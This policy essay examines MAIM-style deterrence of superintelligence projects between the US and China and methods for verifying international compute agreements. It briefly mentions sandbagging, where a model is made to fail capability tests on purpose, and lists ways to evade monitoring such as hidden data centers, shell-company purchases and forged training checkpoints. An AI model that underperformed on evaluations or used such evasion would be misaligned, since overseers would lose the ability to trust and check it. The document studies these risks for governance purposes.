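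MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as MAD does. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this approach to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb. MAIM requires much better information than MAD. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, and the victim can see the missiles coming and knows who launched them. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney find no equivalent in AI development, which can approach superintelligence in small steps.

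The main red line in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", its term for recursive self-improvement by a large fleet of AI systems without human researchers. To enforce it, a government would have to find out, early enough for sabotage to work, what a rival's data centers were working on, how much of the research people still did, and how soon that research might produce something dangerous.

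The rival also has to believe in the threat. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that MAIM needs something close to common knowledge. Each state must be confident that others take superintelligence seriously, that they will act against an attempt to build it, and that their action will either succeed or lead to total war.

### Arnold's objections

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the United States and China cannot observe each other well enough for MAIM to be stable. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers.) Arnold thinks the proposal relies too heavily on compute, chips and data centers as proxies for progress. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much, and DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials partly because its developers had improved their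 algorithms.

Progress may also be too fast for intelligence agencies, which need time to collect evidence and interpret it. A laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before a rival understood what was happening.

The work is also dispersed, which makes it harder to monitor. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models and several more in allied countries, and some have many sites. China may still find it easier to monitor its rival than the United States does, because American companies have lax security while the Chinese government can watch its own researchers closely. Dispersal is less of an obstacle to detecting large training runs, which need large data centers, than to detecting new algorithms, which a small team can develop almost anywhere.

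Arnold's last objection is that espionage can provoke a conflict. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, and the rival cannot know which the spy was after. Both governments therefore have good reason to become more secretive, and a government that fears sabotage may spread false information to make its program look less advanced.

Such problems can produce a false positive or a false negative. In Arnold's example of a false positive, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the effort and China retaliates. In his example of a false negative, American agencies fail to notice that Chinese developers have adopted a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

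### How weak evidence can lead to a strike

The quality of the evidence affects how much a government should revise its estimate of the chance that a rival has crossed a dangerous threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that it starts at 10 percent, which is odds of 1 to 9. It should multiply those odds by how many times likelier the new evidence is if the rival has crossed than if it has not. If the evidence is three times likelier, the odds become 3 to 9, or a 25 percent chance.

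| Evidence | Times likelier if the rival has crossed | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| One proxy | 3 | 25% |
| Five proxies with a single cause | 3 | 25% |
| Five independent proxies | 243 | 96% |
| A confirming event | 1,000 | 99% |

Five independent proxies, each three times as likely if a rival has crossed the threshold, are almost as good as a confirming event, because together they multiply the odds of a crossing by 243 (3⁵). But proxies for AI progress are seldom independent. A rival that builds a large data center will also buy chips, cooling equipment and electricity and hire engineers, whatever it plans to do there. Suppose the rival would build the center with a probability of 60 percent if it had crossed the threshold and 20 percent if it had not, and that the other four signs always follow. An analyst who starts with a 10 percent estimate of a crossing and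 sees all five signs should raise it only to 25 percent, because the other four add nothing to the fact that the rival built a data center. An analyst who treats the signs as independent will report 96 percent.

Now suppose the government considers a missed crossing nine times as bad as a mistaken strike, and assumes that a justified strike always works and has no downside. If p is its belief that the rival has crossed, the expected loss is 9p from waiting and 1 − p from striking, so striking is better once p is above 10 percent. A government that starts at 10 percent is already at that cutoff before it has seen any evidence. One that starts at 5 percent would wait, but a single proxy would raise its belief to 14 percent and it would strike. About 86 percent of such strikes would hit a rival that had not crossed.

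A government's fears matter much less when an event can confirm a crossing. The event raises the government's belief that a crossing has happened above almost any level at which it might act. If a crossing nearly always produces such an event, its absence lowers that belief almost to zero. A nervous government and a calm one would then usually make the same choice. Weak evidence leaves both unsure, and at that level of belief the nervous one attacks while the calm one does not.

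The risk of a mistaken strike also grows over time. Suppose two governments would each strike on seeing a proxy that has a one-in-five chance of appearing in any year without a crossing. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one government strikes by mistake within five years is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. Relations between the United States and China are calmer than this calculation suggests. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), asks why states have not gone beyond export restrictions to threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects. Part of the answer may be that, contrary to the calculation's assumptions, a strike might fail and a government might learn more by waiting.

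If sabotage works only with probability s, and a failed attempt leaves the government no worse off than waiting would, the expected loss from striking becomes (1 − p) + 9p(1 − s). The government should then strike only if p is above 1 / (1 + 9s). The table also shows the result for a government that considers a missed crossing only twice as bad as a mistaken strike.

| Chance that sabotage works | Belief needed if a missed crossing is nine times as costly | Belief needed if it is twice as costly |
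|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 33% |
| 50% | 18% | 50% |
| 20% | 36% | 71% |

Retaliation would raise these figures further.

Waiting is also more attractive if it brings better evidence. Suppose another month of intelligence work would settle the question, but with probability d it would then be too late to act. If p is the believed probability of a crossing, waiting has an expected loss of 9pd. Waiting is then better than striking at once if d is below one-third when p is 25 percent, or below about 70 percent when p is 14 percent. The American monitors of 1949 could tolerate 111 false alerts because they had time to collect more samples and nobody had to act on the first filter.

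### Can sabotage stop a project?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, published an early critique of MAIM questioning whether its threat is credible. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarizes their argument that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to prevent the attack, which gives both sides a reason to hurry. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each government watched the other with near paranoia.

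Smaller attacks might only cause delays, because developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which delayed both sides without stopping them.

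Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage. They point out that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that most laboratories have poor security, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Their account and Abecassis's are compatible if sabotage usually delays a rival by months. That delay may be enough for a government that only wants to avoid falling far behind, but not for one that wants to prevent superintelligence altogether.

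Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with the RAND analysts about whether states should make their AI projects harder to attack. MAIM depends on the projects staying vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja want governments not to harden them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect an attack to achieve much. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose making the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilized the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War.

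The calculation above supports resilience, at least when the evidence is poor. If sabotage works one time in five instead of every time, the frightened government must be 36 percent confident before it strikes, and a single weak proxy is no longer enough. But partial resilience is dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a MAIM-like threat would rest on missiles alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favors raising both visibility and the ability to sabotage, since a regime based on such threats needs enough of both to be stable. More sabotage capability without better visibility would make mistakes more likely.

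### How clear does a red line have to be?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to their critics that the intelligence recursion already gives MAIM a useful red line, and that deterrence does not require a precise one. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Laws also constrain people with terms as loose as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague to deter anyone, but they think governments could begin with an approximate line and clarify it through talks, or through minor sabotage if talks fail.

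These examples involve a different kind of uncertainty. If a cyberattack shut down the power grid, Americans would notice at once, so an attacker can only be unsure about the response. But a government might not notice an intelligence recursion in another country. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* observes that Russia is wary of sending aircraft into NATO airspace even though nobody has said exactly when NATO would shoot one down. There too, the uncertainty is about the response, because radar can detect the aircraft. Uncertainty about the punishment can deter a state, but a state that expects nobody to notice has much less to fear.

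False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a state that expects punishment anyway gains less by holding back. As another illustration, suppose that rivals sabotage a state with probability a if it starts a recursion, and with probability b, by mistake, if it does not. Let G be its gain from success and L its loss from sabotage. Starting is worth (1 − a)G − aL on average and holding back is worth −bL, so the threat deters the state only if

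(a − b)L > (1 − a)G.

If rivals could confirm a recursion and always stop it, a would be 1 and b would be 0, and any loss would deter a crossing. If they rely on the earlier proxy, which appears with probability 0.6 after a crossing and 0.2 otherwise, the loss has to exceed the entire gain, which is a hard condition to meet when the gain might be world dominance.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr add that halting a program leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the state may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can limit their threats to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, and leave rivals free to use safer ones. They also say that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. The state would have to spend resources on protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate or allow inspections would help confirm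 its intentions.

Two practical problems remain. The first is salami slicing, in which a state approaches the line in steps too small to justify a response. As AI takes over more of the research at leading companies, a foreign government would have to judge whether work done by thousands of AI agents under a few human supervisors counted as "fully autonomous". The second is that the government might have little time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the period from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, but Abecassis thinks it could be too short for a rival to identify the recursion and respond.

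The other problem is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could demand inspections by threatening sabotage. Abecassis objects that a government can credibly threaten to punish a recursion only if it can detect one, which may require the inspections. The government could instead threaten something it can already observe, such as ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI, but states tend to resist that kind of blackmail.

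Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they attribute this to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM. This is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with perfect safety, but it does not resolve Arnold's concern, because preparing to strike in response to specific signs makes a government more likely to strike when those signs are misleading.

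### Does uncertainty lead to caution or attack?

Arnold describes how mutual fear could lead a government to attack first. Each government reasons that its rival will attack if the rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, and each knows that the other is reasoning the same way. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China in a simple game that leads to mutual sabotage, although both economies would grow fastest if the two cooperated. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so better information about the rival's choice would not change the result. Adding powerful new weapons and preemptive strikes to the model makes the instability worse.

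A different model separates the AI race from a nuclear standoff. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike costs I to carry out and succeeds with probability π. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage D. The attack is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize has to be worth about 12 to justify a strike with a 90 percent chance of success, and 910 to justify one with a 10 percent chance. The fear of retaliation thus makes nuclear powers cautious. In the paper's AGI race, by contrast, the severity of a disaster does not affect the decision to deploy a system, because the rival may deploy a dangerous one anyway, so waiting does not make a disaster less likely.

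This would not hold if one side's restraint reduced the total risk, for instance because two hurried projects are more dangerous than one. The result is also about building and deploying AI, so a government deciding whether to bomb the data centers of a nuclear-armed rival still faces something like the first calculation, in which a failed attack could be ruinous.

History gives some support to the view that uncertainty makes governments cautious. Mowshowitz observes that preventive strikes have been rare even when they would have made strategic sense, and that North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear program. Governments have sometimes acted without a confirming event, as in the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the bombing of Iran in 2025, but neither target had nuclear weapons. Abecassis thinks the uncertainty around superintelligence could make leaders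 either avoid a gamble or assume the worst.

Delaney estimates probabilities for the main steps, assuming the United States is the leader. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as predicted. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's judgments, but Delaney doubts MAIM and still sees a substantial risk of the conflict it describes.

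Mueller helps reconcile the two views in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He points out that a government has little reason not to try an attack with almost no downside, even if it will probably fail. A mistaken missile strike has extremely serious consequences, so uncertainty should discourage missile strikes. A mistaken cyberattack or attempt to corrupt a training run, if covert, has much milder consequences, so a government may try one on weak evidence. Uncertainty is therefore more likely to lead to frequent low-level sabotage, as in Abecassis's tabletop exercises, and the main danger is that one of these operations goes further than its planners intended.

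### Would a faster arrival be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives. In this "pre-AGI zone", which she expects to last 15 to 30 years, governments know that powerful AI is coming but are unsure about each other's abilities, intentions and limits. The longer this period lasts, the more time there is for a fatal mistake. Kreps draws on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which a state that tries to protect itself frightens its neighbors because they cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as examples of what such uncertainty can cause.

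Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis and estimate how a rival would interpret sanctions or a blockade. If several countries ran these simulations using shared methods, their forecasts might converge, and they would be less likely to misread each other. She acknowledges that the systems could repeat the same mistakes or mislead officials who trusted them too much.

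A shorter period of ambiguity is safer only if the annual risk does not rise too much. If each year carries a 3 percent chance of a mistaken attack, the total risk is 46 percent over 20 years and 14 percent over five. But if the faster race raises the annual risk to 12 percent, the five-year total is 47 percent, about the same as for 20 years at 3 percent.

In the collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, gives reasons to expect a higher annual risk. Companies in a close race cut corners on safety and security, and he notes that outside testing of new models had shrunk from many months in some cases to days or weeks. Governments would also have less time to learn what a rival was doing and to negotiate.

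Kreps explicitly assumes moderate transparency, in which important governments and companies can see benchmark results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, even if the details stay secret. Under that assumption, speed may well help, but much of the benefit would come from the transparency. Without it, faster development could leave governments just as ignorant and more rushed. Kreps recognizes that a state might gain by keeping secrets while others are open, and suggests that governments could build transparency in small, verifiable steps.

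The ambiguity might also continue after AGI arrived, since people would probably disagree about whether it had. The nuclear case suggests that even a confirmed crossing might not prevent crises. The Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis both came after the Soviet test of 1949, when each side knew that the other had the bomb. The test did not settle how many bombs the other side had or when it would use them.

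### When a missed date matters less

The more a government expects to lose by missing a crossing, the more pressure it faces to act on weak evidence. If the loss would be moderate or slow to arrive, the government can wait for better evidence. In the second table, the loss from a missed crossing falls from nine times the loss from a mistaken strike to twice. The probability a government must assign to a crossing before attacking then rises from 10 to 33 percent, even if sabotage always works.

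James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, argues that superintelligence would not free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to find and destroy almost every enemy weapon at once, with a plan it could never fully test. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep their controls off computer networks. If Fearon is right, China or the United States could fall behind in AI without risking conquest. Mueller cautions that leaders may act on what they believe about the technology, whether or not it is true.

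Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to be much better at some tasks than others. New discoveries would also take years to test and turn into products or weapons, much as Kapoor and Narayanan expect for AGI in the wider economy. If so, no single date would decide the contest, and a government that noticed an advance several months late could still respond. Mazarr judges that neither Washington nor Beijing yet behaves as though a sudden defeat were near.

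A trailing country may also be able to catch up. Wildeford and Delaney note that China could copy American advances or steal a model's weights, and Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let American companies go first. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, agrees that the gap between countries matters more than either country's absolute level. The commenter counts theft of weights as a mild form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. But a country with far fewer chips might not be able to keep up even with an identical model.

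These arguments are weakest for capabilities that a government can use immediately, such as breaking into computer networks, and for an intelligence recursion. If a recursion made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would soon amount to two and a half years of ordinary progress. A government that expects this will consider discovering one late very dangerous, and it will be under the most pressure to act before it has good evidence.

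## What should monitoring look for if there is no event to detect?

A government monitoring AI would need to track continuously who has the chips and what they are doing with them, because developers can cross a capability threshold without producing a signal like the one that reveals a nuclear test. Satellites and customs records can provide some of this information. The rest has to come from inside data centers, and getting it usually requires the other side's consent.

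Nuclear monitors have worked both with and without an event to detect. Panda and McKeon distinguish arms control verification from IAEA safeguards, and observe that writers on AI often confuse them. In arms control verification, states check each other's compliance with an agreement. Under safeguards, IAEA inspectors check that a country is not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Arms control verification can be remote, like the stations that listen for nuclear tests, or intrusive, like the inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, according to the forum post *if you can't trust then verify*. Russian inspectors did the equivalent in Utah.

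AI monitoring has more in common with nuclear safeguards than with test detection. An enrichment plant can lawfully make reactor fuel, so activity there doesn't prove a violation. IAEA inspectors keep accounts of the material and try to notice a diversion in time for other governments to respond. For unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which someone could make into a bomb within weeks, their goal is to detect a diversion within a month. For low-enriched uranium, which would take much more work to make into a bomb, they allow a year. A data center's owner could also turn a lawful facility to a forbidden use, but could do it in hours. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore need accounts as careful as the IAEA's, even though the two governments distrust each other as much as the Cold War rivals did.

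### A deal to declare large training runs

Daley describes an example of such an agreement. The American and Chinese governments would have to declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of compute, and failing to declare one would be a violation. National laws would require developers, cloud companies and operators of large data centers to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving evidence. A technical secretariat run by both governments would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask for access to a site if they did not match. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences.

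Daley does not choose a threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in California's law, the agreement would cover GPT-6 Astra but not most of Anthropic's 2026 models. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would complete a run of that size in 29 days.

The agreement would give warning of a large run without limiting it. Daley thinks both governments might want this if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, since each would then gain more from avoiding surprises than from concealing its own work. But if a big enough lead could be decisive, the leader would give away its advantage by providing warning, so it would have no reason to join.

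NIPP (2026), an American think tank, objects to the whole approach. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that countries compete over the compute, chip factories, talent and energy behind it. Arms control counts and caps weapons, and it wasn't designed for that kind of industrial competition. The objection is stronger against caps than against Daley's agreement, which would let both countries build as many data centers as they liked. But it helps explain why a government that thinks it is winning the industrial competition might refuse even to give warning.

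### What a rival can check on its own

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of checking compliance by whose cooperation they require. A state can use five of them without the suspected country's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Another three require access to data centers, chip factories or developers' offices. The last two require chipmakers to build in automatic location tracking or a way for chips to report forbidden uses.

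The five methods that need no permission are best at detecting preparations. A surge in chip imports far beyond what a country's declared data centers need would suggest a hidden one, possibly long before anyone trained a model there. With effort, but without exotic technology, a government could evade these methods by putting a data center underground or inside a power plant, buying equipment through shell companies, or using older or domestically made chips that never cross a border.

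They are much worse at detecting a particular training run. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a site's computation from its energy use, but acknowledge that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. By the earlier power figures, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 97 gigawatt-hours on H100s and about 50 on Blackwells. A site that used 100 gigawatt-hours in a year could have completed one such run on H100s, two on Blackwells, or none if it spent the year serving customers.

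Inspectors inside the building could count the chips and identify their type, which would remove much of this uncertainty. They would still have trouble telling what the chips had been doing the week before. Wasil and colleagues think that data center inspections could probably detect unauthorized training only if the chips kept logs of their activity. Otherwise the inspectors would have to arrive during the run. If they visited at random times, on average once every 90 days, they would have a 28 percent chance of arriving during a 29-day run and a 72 percent chance of arriving during a 116-day run, the length estimated earlier for GPT-6 Astra.

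### Checking what a developer declares

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. A government has to confirm that the other side's declarations about its compute use are accurate and that the declared uses follow the rules. It also has to confirm that there are no large undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centers. They argue that the whole system is about as reliable as its weakest part, because a government planning to cheat will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to catch.

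"Verifying International Agreements on AI" describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips: one taps the network between chips, and the other uses sensors to measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

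The chip-based layer would work through signed certificates. Each chip would hold a secret digital key that its owner could not read or change, and would start only with approved software. This software would record which code and data had produced which model, then sign the record with the key to create a certificate. An inspector could check the signature mathematically, much as a web browser checks that a bank's website is genuine. In Daley's agreement, certificates from all the chips in a data center would show whether the owner had trained a model above the threshold, and could do so while the run was still going on.

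A limited version of this already exists as open-source software, and the UK AI Security Institute has used related chip features in a pilot to test a model confidentially with Anthropic. But these features were not designed to withstand a hostile government that has the chips in its own buildings. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke into a certified Intel security component. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Owners could not repair flaws in the hardware itself and might have to replace the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The United States and China would also have to trust chips that the other side had designed or made.

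Inspectors could also check a declaration by repeating part of the training. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. The inspectors choose a few intervals at random, load the copy from the start of each one, and repeat the declared training on chips they trust. If the declaration is true, the resulting weights should nearly match the developer's next copy. Small differences are normal, because many chips working together do not always round numbers the same way.

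Checking a training run by repeating parts of it can take little compute. If a developer divided a run into 10,000 intervals and falsified 5 percent of them, inspectors who repeated 60 chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false interval, using 0.6 percent of the original compute. If the developer falsified only 0.5 percent, the inspectors' chance would fall to 26 percent. A developer might also be able to forge a convincing set of saved copies of the model for training that never happened, so inspectors would need further tests to detect forgeries.

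### Finding what nobody declared

Even a perfect check of the declared runs would not reveal an undeclared one. To rule out undeclared runs in a known data center, Baker and colleagues propose "compute accounting." Inspectors would use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work the chips had done, subtract the declared work, and see whether much was left over. Another possible sign of secret use is an owner reporting that the declared jobs ran suspiciously slowly.

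The leftover amount is meaningful only if it is larger than the measurement error. If Colossus 2 were full of Blackwell chips, they could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations in a year at the speed assumed earlier. An error of 5 percent would be about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to hide eight runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, or well over a hundred post-training runs of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the example used earlier. Network taps could reduce the error by recording samples of the data that chips exchange, but tapping every connection would require manufacturers to redesign some of the most advanced parts of the equipment. Taps would also be useless if the owner encrypted the data and kept the key.

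Hidden data centers are a separate problem. Inspectors could track chips from the factory until their owners destroyed them, checking a random sample along the way to confirm that each was where its owner claimed. Chips already in circulation would be harder to trace, as the wide range of estimates for smuggling into China suggests. A more drastic solution is to build chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a digital license. A stolen or hidden chip would soon be useless, but whoever issued the licenses could also shut down a rival's economy, so both governments would probably insist on a say in any shutdown.

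Daley's agreement would also need other countries to cooperate, because a Chinese or American company could train a model on rented chips abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This export control may close part of the gap, but it doesn't show China what American companies are doing.

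### How much of this could work soon?

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could already verify many kinds of agreement with existing hardware. But these are mostly agreements to pool resources for a common goal, or to share knowledge or chips with a country that the sender trusts not to misuse them. States cannot yet verify rules about what data centers compute, which Daley's agreement would need. Harack and colleagues think they could within a few years, if governments made a serious effort. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years of work, since no army wants a rival examining its weapons.

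In their main scheme for data centers, each side would install simple, single-purpose verification devices in its data centers, and the two would set up a separate data center that both had inspected and trusted. The developer's records would go into the shared data center, which would run the agreed checks and release only the results. They designed the scheme to work even if algorithms improve quickly and developers can train large models across many small sites. Inspectors would have to cover those small sites too, so the system would have to be much bigger than one limited to places like Colossus 2. Baker and colleagues set a narrower scope that leaves out smaller projects. A project near the lower limit of that scope, running five thousand H100s for three months, would complete about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

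| Method | What it could catch | How soon | What would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, energy, customs and financial records | Large new sites and chip purchases | Often before training starts | Small sites; a change of use at a known site |
| Visits to data centers | Missing or undeclared chips | At the next visit | Short runs between visits |
| Certificates from chips | Undeclared or falsely described runs | During the run | Work on hacked, older or hidden chips |
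| Re-running samples | False declarations | After the developer hands over its records | Runs that nobody declared |
| Compute accounting | Large undeclared jobs at known sites | Once enough work is missing from the accounts | Jobs smaller than the measurement error |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that enough people know about | Unpredictable | Small, loyal teams |

Timing matters as much as coverage because, as Daley puts it, a system that detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." Daley therefore wants chips to report during training and inspectors to be able to demand access quickly. Of the methods in the table, only certificates from chips would reliably provide reports during training, and they are among the least ready.

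A training-compute threshold would miss most of the less visible ways to increase capability, including fine-tuning, distillation, theft of weights, better tools and extra inference compute. A developer could declare a run honestly, pass every check and still improve the model afterward. Daley accepts this and regards training compute as a useful but temporary warning sign, which governments would have to replace as the technology changed.

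### Access that reassures also exposes

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have studied why arms control agreements are so rare. As Daley summarizes their argument, a government needs to see enough to be sure its rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it defeat that rival in a later war. The problem is worst when a state cannot monitor from outside and has to send inspectors into places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side.

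Daley illustrates this with work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, so a satellite can count silos without learning much else. A fermentation tank can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. This is partly why the treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspection system. A large data center is as easy to find as a silo, but its contents are as ambiguous as the tank's.

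Under Daley's agreement, inspectors checking whether a training run had crossed the threshold might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. They could learn from the answers how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work, and how its best laboratory trains models. A government considering sabotage could also use a list of data centers to choose targets. Baker and colleagues find that risk manageable, because the United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar one and still told each other where their nuclear bases were.

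Cryptography could limit what inspectors see. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without showing the data. An inspector would learn only that a run was below the threshold. AI systems might eventually act as inspectors too, since their memory could be erased after a detailed investigation. However, Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone knows when these systems will be reliable enough.

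Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot when combined. If a government knew only that a run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and could ask whether the run had crossed any threshold the government chose, ten answers would be enough to determine the amount to within 1 percent. An agreement with one fixed threshold would prevent this, but monthly reports of which sites had passed could still reveal when a company was preparing a new model.

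Daley's main claim is that better analysis makes the problem worse. The software that finds an illegal training run in a mass of records can also find secrets in them, especially when analysts combine the records with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping data. A government also has to consider what its rival might learn from the same records in ten years, with better AI, so it hands over fewer records. The rival is then less sure that the government is complying and demands more access, which increases the fear of spying.

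The claim is plausible, but Daley argues for it without measuring the effect. Better analysis helps both detection and spying, and Daley does not show that it helps spying more. Much of the spying would also happen without an agreement, since governments can already study satellite images and job advertisements. Still, the inspected government decides how much access to give, and its fear of what a rival might learn could be enough to prevent a deal.

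Daley suggests designing the system so that the inspected country can verify exactly what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has tested a whole system against a hostile state. Daley also wants the two countries' experts to start testing methods together before treaty negotiations begin. Scientists did this for the test ban, developing and testing its monitoring methods for two decades before governments adopted them, but AI changes too quickly for a process that slow.

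Testing cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. If inspectors checked 200 data centers a month and each check had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, they would have about 24 false alarms a year. In 1963, by comparison, the American and Soviet governments could not agree whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. Politicians opposed to an agreement could present each unexplained alarm as proof that verification had failed, and Daley expects some to demand impossibly high standards so that they can do this. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with mild responses, such as asking for an explanation, and moving on to a focused investigation or a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips only if doubts remain.

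### Events that governments could agree on

Governments could also create a confirming event by agreeing that a particular test result or announcement will count as one. Such an event could show what a model can do, identify the date and the developer responsible, and reach both governments in a form they had already accepted, though someone could still suppress it.

A joint evaluation would be the closest equivalent to a test explosion. In the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, American and Soviet scientists used their own instruments to measure an explosion at each other's test sites, which helped each side calibrate its distant seismic readings. In an AI version, experts from two countries could run the same cyber or biology tests on a new model from each country and learn how well their outside estimates matched the models' actual capabilities.

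A developer could cheat on a model test by submitting an inferior model or by making a good one fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open problems in testing models. Chip certificates could help with the first kind of cheating by proving that the tested model came from a declared training run, but they would not show whether it was performing as well as it could.

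The United States and China have not agreed to test models together. American and British institutes jointly tested China's Kimi K3, but as outsiders. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the American and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models. This would be useful because a joint test requires agreement on a method, but it would not tell either government what the other's models can do.

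A simpler option is for the two governments to agree on a list of results, such as a model breaking into a specified practice network without human help, and promise to notify each other within days when a domestic developer achieves one. A developer might avoid having anything to report by never running the tests, so the agreement would have to require them at regular intervals. Companies can choose whether to publish benchmark scores, but under these rules a missing notification would mean that either no model had passed or someone had broken the agreement.

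No such duty exists between countries, though some domestic laws contain parts of one. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the Act's compute threshold. California requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. These reports go to the developer's own regulators, and foreign governments learn only what those regulators choose to share.

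Whistleblowers could expose a failure to notify. The developers of GPT-4 publicly credited 287 contributors, and Google credited 1,254 for its Gemini model, according to figures collected by Baker and colleagues. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. For a team of 20, it would be only 18 percent. A government that wanted to cheat would choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, which would become easier as AI systems took over more of the work.

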